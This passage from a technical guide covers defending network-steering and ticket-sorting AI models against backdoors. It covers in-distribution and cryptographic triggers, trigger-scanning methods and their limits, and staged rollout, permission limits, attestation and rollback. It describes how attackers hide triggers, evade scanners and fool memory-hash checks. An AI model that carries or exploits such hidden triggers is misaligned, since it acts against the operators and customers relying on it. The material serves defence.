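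However, such a common trigger is easy to find, because any test that includes busy cells will show the model misbehaving. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would instead combine several ordinary conditions, such as a load between 83% and 84%, a particular error rate and a particular mix of phones. If each condition held 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would coincide in one window in a million. With one window a second, this would happen about once every 12 days in each cell.

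Researchers call these in-distribution triggers. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) hypothesizes that they are harder to detect. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) defines them as conditions that fall within the expected range of the environment but very rarely occur together, and notes that few researchers had followed up the idea.

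For this kind of trigger, the operator has to watch the decisions rather than the inputs. It can run the previous version or a simple steering rule on the same measurements and look for cases where the new model makes a much worse choice. This works only if the comparison model doesn't contain the same backdoor, so a rule the operator wrote itself is safer than the supplier's last release.

### Reconstructing triggers in language models

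Any phrase a customer could type into a ticket assistant could be a trigger, and there are far too many to try. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the candidates by getting the model to output its training data.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, trigger included.
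2. It collects the fragments of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three things: whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, whether its answer becomes more predictable, and whether the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten highest-scoring fragments on more prompts. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, the scanner reports a backdoor.

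Predictability here means low entropy. If four words are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers entropy in this way.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because partial or approximate versions also tend to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

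| Test | Model sizes (weights) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors that produce a fixed phrase | 270 million to 14 billion | Found 36 of 41 (87.8%) |
| Backdoors that produce insecure code | About 4 to 8 billion | Found 5 of 6 |
| Clean models | – | No false alarms in 13 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

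The fixed-phrase backdoors also favoured the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the models Microsoft poisoned contained the trigger, which gave each model many chances to memorise it. An attacker could use far fewer examples containing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore near misses, which would make the trigger less fuzzy.

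The scanner's last step also checks only for specific harms, which were repeated answers in one test and insecure code in the other. It would miss a backdoor that sends one customer's fault reports to the billing team. To look for such a backdoor, the operator would have to write its own final check, for example by comparing which team the model assigns to each of 200 old tickets with and without the suspicious fragment.

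Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model files and cannot work through a hosted interface. An operator that rents its ticket assistant would therefore have to ask the provider to run the scan. The paper also recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

An outside test has since cast doubt on how often the first step works, though one test is not enough to estimate the scanner's detection rate. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. About 5% of the examples used to train their backdoors contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment, which may explain the difference in results.

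Their own method works without memorised text. It takes a public model that the defender believes to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns everything except the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads those where they differ most.

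Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the relevant prompts rose to the top ten, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, while random ordering scored about 0.02 or less. The researchers made sure that some prompts covered topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. That assumption is reasonable for a backdoor about a well-known subject, but less likely to hold for a trigger such as an unusual serial number in a fault report.

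### A backdoor that no test can find

Better scanners may not be able to close this gap completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable unless the defender can break modern cryptography. Their results concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The attacker can use a secret key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

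One theorem covers defenders who can only send inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient test can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions disagree. (An efficient test is one whose running time does not explode as the problem grows.)

The backdoor treats certain digits of the input as a message and others as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. In a steering model, these digits could be the last decimal places of the measurements. A tester without the private key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, for the same reason that an outsider cannot forge the signature on a software package. The theorem does not rule out detection by a defender who can read the weights, because they might notice the part of the model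 that checks signatures.

Another theorem covers defenders who have the weights and all the training data, but it applies only to particular training methods. One is random Fourier features, which passes the inputs through randomly chosen wave functions and learns how to combine the results. The supplier trains the model correctly on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell this model from one that wasn't tampered with, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. The paper gives a similar proof for a neural network with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

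Neither result shows that any supplier has done this. The theorem for defenders with full access rules out a scanner that could certify every possible model as clean, but it does not cover the many-layered networks in large language models or the reinforcement learning behind the Colosseum xApp.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot have this kind of protection. If a given number of labelled examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training to build a trigger detector. The argument does not apply to the 2022 backdoors, because the attacker plants them through the random numbers or directly in the weights.

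Kaneko assumes that the defender already has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and does not explain how to find them. An operator would usually have such a set only after an attack, and could then use it to search other models from the same supplier.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The supplier could prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers that it did not choose alone. This proof takes a lot of computation, and it works best when the operator has specified the training and is only renting the supplier's computers. The operator could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but a signature-based backdoor can survive this.

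The operator can also add random noise to the inputs. If the trigger is in the sixth decimal place of a signal measurement, a little noise will scramble it and barely affect the model's normal decisions. The attacker can respond by putting the trigger in more significant digits, where the noise needed to destroy it would ruin those decisions too.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which aims to remove the effects of hidden triggers without detecting them. To get an answer for a given input, the defender queries the model on other, random-looking inputs and works out the answer from the replies, without ever submitting the original input.

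For example, version 2.2 of the steering model should give a cell with signal 0.6 and free capacity 0.7 a score of 0.66. Suppose a backdoor makes the model score this exact cell at zero. The operator can instead query a cell with values 0.2 and 0.3, which scores 0.26, and one with values 0.4 and 0.4, which scores 0.40, then add the scores to get 0.66. By repeating this with many random splits and combining the sums in a way that resists outliers, the operator gets the right score even if the backdoor corrupts a few of the results.

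This method needs no access to the weights, and it works even against a backdoor that nobody can detect. But the correct answers must follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Good steering does not fit a linear formula, as the farming example showed, and a language model's replies are even further from any such pattern.

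An operator can also accept that a backdoor may be present and limit what the model can do. The minimum-signal rule suggested earlier would also stop a trigger from sending phones to very weak cells. A backdoor could still crowd phones into a nearly full cell with a strong signal, so the operator would need a limit on load as well.

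## Releasing an update in stages and taking it back

Version 2.3 of the steering model may still contain a fault or a backdoor after these checks, so the operator should let it affect few customers at first, limit what it can do to them, and be ready to withdraw it. The earlier test results supported using version 2.3 in rural and city cells, with a rule against moving customers to very weak cells, and keeping version 2.2 in stadiums and stations.

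### Five stages

The durations and limits in this plan are illustrations.

| Stage | Start when | Lasts at least | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The update has passed its tests and staff have rehearsed the return to 2.2 | 2 weeks | 2.3 breaks a hard limit, answers late, or disagrees with 2.2 much more often than in the replay |
| 20 low-risk cells | Engineers can explain the disagreements | 1 week | An emergency test call fails, or more than 0.7% of calls drop |
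| 257 cells on 2.3 and 257 matched cells on 2.2 | The 20 cells raise no unexplained alerts | 2 weeks | An emergency test call fails, or significantly more calls drop on 2.3 |
| 10%, 30%, then 60% of rural and city cells | The upper bound on the increase in dropped calls is below 0.10 points | 1 week each | An emergency test call fails, or any region or cell type gets clearly worse |
| All rural and city cells except a comparison group | The 60% group passes | Until support for 2.2 ends | As above |

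In shadow mode, version 2.3 receives live measurements and chooses cells, but version 2.2 still makes the handovers. This reveals late answers, missing inputs and odd choices at no risk to calls. Shadow mode can't show whether version 2.3 drops more calls, because its choices are not carried out. The platform should block the new version's commands, since a malicious xApp could send them even when set to shadow mode. Even with its commands blocked, malicious code could copy any data the xApp receives.

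The low-risk cells should overlap with others, so that phones can switch to another cell, and should not serve a hospital. They also need enough traffic to test the model.

For the matched comparison, the operator pairs cells with similar traffic, surroundings and past drop rates, then randomly picks one cell in each pair to run version 2.3. Paired cells should not be neighbours, because a steering model that pushes phones out of one cell changes the load in its neighbours. If the drop rate rises from 0.50% to 0.56% in cells on version 2.3 and from 0.50% to 0.55% in the matched cells during the same storm, the update accounts for about 0.01 percentage points of the rise.

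Success at one stage is evidence about the next only if the operator keeps the same settings and procedures. In September 2025, Optus had 18 firewalls to upgrade. The first 15 upgrades went well, but the sixteenth blocked emergency calls. Engineers had isolated the equipment this time, which they had not done in the six previous upgrades of that type, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the Schott review. An operator that changes a setting or procedure partway through a release should go back a stage.

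The stopping rules should also apply automatically. During the Optus upgrade, Nokia dismissed an alert it had received. Optus received a separate alert and asked Nokia whether it was related to the work, but investigated no further. The review called this astounding. Surfing Complexity objects that alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous and that the review never asked why these had seemed harmless. Either way, software that halts the release until someone explains the alert would be safer than relying on an engineer's first guess.

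Suppliers may stage releases too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) recommends that software makers release updates in phases, so that a fault doesn't reach every customer at once. An operator should ask where it falls in the supplier's release sequence, because it may be part of the trial group for other customers.

### How many calls the comparison needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise in dropped calls from 0.5% to 0.6%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.006, the number of independent calls needed on each version is:

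n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives about 86,000 calls. But calls in one cell share terrain, load and equipment, so they are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls from each cell and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same cell. With 1,000 calls per cell and a correlation of 0.002, the design effect is about 3, and the operator needs about 257,000 calls, or 257 cells, on each version.

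Here, even a correlation of 0.002 means that cells' true drop rates typically differ from the average by about 0.3 percentage points, three times the rise the operator is trying to detect.

Waiting longer does little to reduce the number of cells needed. With 10,000 calls from each cell, the operator would still need about 180 cells per version, and under this formula the number can't fall below 172. Comparing each cell with its own past can help, because it removes differences that existed before the update. The trial still has to last two weeks, because a busy cell can supply 1,000 calls in a few hours that don't include a rush hour or a weekend.

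The 20-cell stage is much less sensitive. Even with a week of calls and 20 comparison cells, the rate would have to rise from 0.5% to about 0.8% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The stage is meant to catch severe failures while they affect only a few cells.

Failing to detect a rise in the drop rate is also not enough to widen the release, since the trial has a 20% chance of missing one. Under the plan, the operator therefore widens the release only if the upper bound on the increase, calculated as in the acceptance tests, is below the 0.10-point margin. If 257 cells on each version show the same drop rate, that bound is about 0.06 points. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. An operator that applies the 5% test after each of ten equal batches of calls has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should require stronger evidence at the early checks,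 except for emergency calls.

### Triggers that outlast the trial

The stages before full release take eight weeks in total. Malicious code that waits 90 days after installation will pass every stage. So will a backdoor whose trigger the attacker sends only after the release is complete, or one that works only in a cell outside the trial. A natural trigger condition that arises at random about once a year has an 86% chance of not occurring in those eight weeks.

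A more frequent trigger can occur without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, three ordinary conditions coincided in one in a million measurement windows. If each cell produced one window a second, 257 cells would meet that trigger about 22 times a day, among 22 million windows, and those few bad seconds would not noticeably change the drop rate.

Keeping some cells on version 2.2 after full release helps, because a sudden difference between those cells and the updated ones would suggest that the new model is the cause. This works only while the supplier still fixes security flaws in version 2.2, and in this example those fixes end on 30 September. After that, the operator depends on limits that hold however badly the model behaves.

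### Limits outside the model

The platform that runs an application can restrict what the application reads and changes. A steering xApp, for example, needs to request handovers but not to switch cells off. The central problem in *Security of xApps* (Grottendieck, 2025), a talk from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, is that near-real-time RICs grant the permissions an xApp requests without checking them. The office's prototype uses a language model to compare each requested permission with a description of the xApp's task, and an administrator then decides. The check is meant to run at installation, at every update or downgrade, and at regular intervals, such as daily.

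The office tested the tool on seven demonstration xApps and altered copies with extra permissions. The best results were a detection rate of 81.9% and a false-alarm rate under 0.2%. The tool misses almost a fifth of the unnecessary permissions, which is too many for it to decide alone. Each language model ran 2,800 tests, but these covered only 28 cases. A supplier that writes both the description and the permission request can make them match, so the operator should write the description. Riggio recommends reviewing permissions at least quarterly and reducing them automatically when a version changes.

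The next limit applies to the application's outputs. Suppose a business slice's normal guaranteed rate is 40 megabits per second. A rule that an rApp may lower it by no more than 5% a day would prevent a sudden cut, but after two weeks of maximum cuts the rate would be about 19.5. The operator therefore also needs a fixed range, such as 36 to 44, and a person who can override it in a real emergency. For steering, limiting how often the xApp may move the same phone would also slow the cycle between applications described earlier.

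Riggio's monitor, which compares an rApp's A1 policies with its past ones, can catch some manipulation inside the permitted range. The operator can record the policies used for comparison during a probation period, before the rApp gets full authority. An rApp that stays dormant during probation will pass, but the operator will have a clean record to compare with its later policies.

The monitor needs storage and staff. At one policy a second, the load is 86,400 policies a day for each rApp. Riggio gives 864,000, which is the total for ten rApps. A false-alarm rate of up to 1% on groups of 200 policies would mean up to four false alarms a day for each rApp.

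If an application breaks a limit or stops responding, a fallback controller has to steer the phones. A simple one could keep each phone on its strongest cell unless that cell is nearly full. It would balance load less well than a trained model, but engineers could read all its rules. It should run in the base stations or on separate equipment, so that it keeps working if the near-real-time RIC fails, and it should not use the supplier's model.

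A person should approve rare actions with large effects, such as switching off a cell in an area no other cell covers or changing a policy across a whole region. Nobody can approve individual handovers, and an engineer who receives 100 requests an hour will soon approve them without reading them. The operator can set the threshold for approval so that only a few requests a day need it.

### Checks while the applications run

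*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) describes three further checks that protect a near-real-time RIC during operation. The researchers tested them with an open-source RIC and a commercial network emulator.

| Check | What it examines | Detected in tests | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message inspector | Incoming E2 messages, for patterns from 100 known attacks | 100% | 0.13 milliseconds per measurement report |
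| Poisoning detector | Sequences of ten measurement records from a phone | 98.0–99.4% of poisoned records | 0.15 milliseconds per record |
| xApp attestation | A hash of the running xApp's memory | Every code injection tried | About 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte |

The test's design guaranteed the inspector a perfect score, because the emulator inserted the same patterns that the inspector checked for. The researchers acknowledge that the inspector can't recognise new attacks that match no pattern on its list.

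The poisoning detector is a small neural network that learns how measurements normally change over time. It found nearly all the altered records when a simulated attacker inflated the average and spread of a phone's measurements by factors of 1.2 to 1.5, but it might miss a slower or subtler attack. Its false-alarm rate was 0.01–0.02%. If 500 phones each send a record every second, they produce 43 million records a day, so even the lower rate means more than 4,000 false alarms a day. Software can discard those records, but there are too many for people to investigate.

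Together, the inspector and detector delayed the data by an average of about 7 milliseconds with 50 phones and 77 with 500. The longest delay was just under 80 milliseconds. That is short enough for a one-second control loop but too long for a 10-millisecond one, and the researchers let very fast xApps bypass the detector. The detector's delay grows with the number of phones and, at the measured speed, would reach 1.5 seconds with 10,000, so a large network would have to split the work among several machines.

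Attestation works by challenge and response. The RIC sends a fresh random number, and a small program inside the xApp hashes the xApp's memory together with that number. The RIC does the same with a trusted copy and compares the results. The random number prevents the xApp from replaying an old answer. In the tests this happened every five seconds, outside the control loop. (The paper gives 2.6 milliseconds for the first and supposedly slowest check of an 8.5-megabyte xApp, which is less than 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte implies. Either delay is small.)

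The hash shows only that the hashed memory matches the trusted copy. If the supplier delivered a backdoored xApp, the trusted copy contains the backdoor too, and every check will pass. The checks also pass when the measurements contain a trigger, because the trigger changes the xApp's inputs but not its program. The hash doesn't cover a model on a separate inference host, and the checks miss code that appears and disappears between them.

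Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the xApp can also keep an untouched copy of the program for hashing and run malicious code elsewhere. Special hardware could make this harder, but they did not use it because O-RAN controllers are supposed to run on ordinary servers from many manufacturers.

### Returning to the last good version

Rolling back a model works only if the operator also restores the software and settings it was built for. In the earlier example, version 2.4 measures free capacity as a percentage rather than a fraction. If the operator restores the weights of version 2.2 but keeps the new input file, free capacity counts 100 times too much. A distant cell with signal 0.15 and 95% free capacity then scores about 57, while a nearby cell with signal 0.7 and 40% free capacity scores about 24, so phones go to the emptiest cell almost regardless of signal.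 The operator should store the weights, input file, limits, xApp release and alarm thresholds as one item, and test them together.

Returning to an earlier version has long been part of telecom software management. In the 3GPP procedure reproduced in iTecSpec's *7.7 Software Management*, the operator validates software after activating it and, if it rejects the software, goes back to an earlier version. Microsoft's *Safe upgrade practices* describes an automated tool that, when part of an operator's network software fails during an upgrade, can either pause for diagnosis or return the parts it has already upgraded to their starting state. Pausing makes the fault easier to study but leaves customers on a mixture of versions, so it suits a laboratory better than a live network.

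Undoing a faulty change does not always end the outage it caused. On 22 February 2024, a configuration error disconnected every device from AT&T's mobile network. According to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*, the rollback took almost two hours, but full restoration took at least 12 hours because the systems that register devices were overwhelmed. If 50 million phones tried to reconnect to a system that could register 2,000 a second, the last would wait almost seven hours. Converge Digest's *Network configuration error blamed for AT&T wireless outage* reports that AT&T has since increased its registration capacity and made peer review compulsory before maintenance.

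The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024) reminded operators of practices that could have prevented or reduced that outage, nearly all of them about a decade old or older. They include documenting a plan for backing out of a change and making contractors follow the current procedure. At Optus the next year, Nokia used an outdated procedure from 2022.

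The operator should rehearse the switch on a few live cells at a quiet hour, and time it. It should also restore cells in groups, since suddenly changing the steering model across the whole network could trigger many handovers at once. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends regular restoration tests and quarterly discussion exercises. In its sample roles, one incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and the engineers are responsible for doing it. The Optus and Telstra failures both began in the small hours, so the operator needs an incident commander on the night shift.

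### Evidence, revocation and warnings

The framework calls for staff to make forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before they contain an incident. That conflicts with restoring emergency calls first, but the operator can avoid most of the conflict by continuously saving recent inputs, outputs and settings on a separate machine, so the evidence already exists when staff roll back the update. For a language model, the saved outputs are essential because the same prompt may produce a different answer later.

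After the rollback, the operator has to make sure the bad version doesn't return. An automatic update manager may treat version 2.2 as outdated and reinstall version 2.3. The operator should block version 2.3 by its hash in the SMO and on the inference host, and revoke any passwords and access tokens the application held.

Revoking the supplier's signing certificate is a bigger step. It makes sense if someone has stolen the key, but it may also make the platform reject version 2.2, which the supplier signed with the same key. An operator can keep using version 2.2 if it approved that version by its hash, added its own signature, and set up the platform to accept that approval.

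Other operators may be running the same file. A first warning needs only the supplier's name, the version, the hash and the symptoms, so the operator can send it before knowing the cause. The operator should also phone the supplier and meet any legal reporting deadlines. Details of a working trigger should go to a smaller group, because those details would help an attacker wherever version 2.3 is still active. A corrected version then starts again in shadow mode.

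### Harm that remains after the model has gone

A small example shows when Riggio's untested claim, that other models can keep performing badly after a malicious policy is gone, would hold.

Suppose business customers need 40 megabits per second, and a malicious policy limits their slice to 30. Another model sets the slice's capacity each day to the amount customers used the day before. After the operator removes the policy, the model keeps capacity at 30 because customers used 30 the day before. They still can't use more than 30, so capacity never returns to 40.

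If the second model adds 10% to yesterday's use, capacity rises from 30 to 33, 36.3 and 39.9, and meets the full need on the fourth day. Its error also fades if it learns from something its own decisions don't restrict, such as how much data customers tried to send. A model that closes a tenth of the gap each day would have about a third of its error left after ten days and 4% after thirty. Riggio's claim is therefore right for systems that never depart from what they have learned, but not for every network. An experiment could settle it for a particular platform by removing the malicious rApp and comparing recovery with and without a reset of the other models.

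An operator that has withdrawn a bad update should list every model that trained on live data while the update was installed. It can return those models to versions from before the installation, or retrain them without the affected records. Those records go back to the installation date, which may be months before anyone noticed a problem. Excluding months of data also means the models lose what they learned about new buildings and new phones. The operator should also reset alarm baselines and reconsider decisions people made from the bad data, such as a capacity plan based on growth that never happened.

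### When the old hosted model no longer exists

Unlike a model file, which an operator can keep for years, a hosted model is available only until the provider retires it. After that, requests to the old version fail, and an operator that finds a fault in the replacement a week later has nothing to return to. Only the provider could restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The release record should therefore state when the rollback plan expires, and the operator should finish its staged release well before then.

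After that date, the operator needs another fallback that already works. For a ticket assistant, it could be a second provider's model or a smaller open-weight model on the operator's own machines. The operator has to test its prompts on that model as well, because prompts written for one model may work badly on another. Staff could also sort the tickets themselves, but 5,000 tickets a day at two minutes each would occupy about 21 people. If a simple keyword rule could pick out the most urgent tenth, two people could sort those while the rest waited.

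### When the update fixes an urgent flaw

A slower rollout leaves the old model's flaws in place for longer. The techpartner.news article *ACMA takes Optus Mobile to court over 2025 Triple Zero outage* reports that Telstra's chief executive told a Senate inquiry a missed software update was one of the likely causes of the July 2026 outage.

A rough estimate can help the operator decide how fast to release an update. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting a flaw, and an attack would drop a million calls. Each day of delay then leads to 10,000 dropped calls on average. If a rushed fix has a 2% chance of being faulty and would drop 200,000 calls before staff withdrew it, rushing leads to 4,000 dropped calls on average, so waiting even one day is worse. If the daily chance of attack is only 0.01%, a two-week trial that catches the fault leads to 1,400 dropped calls on average,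 so the trial is better than rushing. These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to call every update urgent. The Schott review found that the Optus firewall upgrade had been wrongly classified as urgent.

An operator can release even an urgent update in stages. If busy cells handle 10,000 calls a day, comparing fewer than 20 cells on each version could reveal a doubling of the drop rate within four hours. The operator could then widen the release overnight and look for smaller effects later. Meanwhile, it can tighten the application's limits, or switch to the fallback controller if the flaw is in the model being replaced.

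Changes made to support an update should also be released in stages. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a critical software flaw. An internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a different system that does not roll changes out gradually. That second change caused a 25-minute outage affecting about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to TechInformed. An operator could make the same mistake by releasing a new steering model in stages while changing an alarm threshold everywhere at once.

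Emergency changes also need an end date. Before its outage, Optus had cut the time an emergency call keeps trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10, because some Google phones could not retry after a failed call. Google fixed the phones with a software update, but Optus kept the short setting. The Schott review found that this setting was the only significant difference in how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since restored the 600 seconds.
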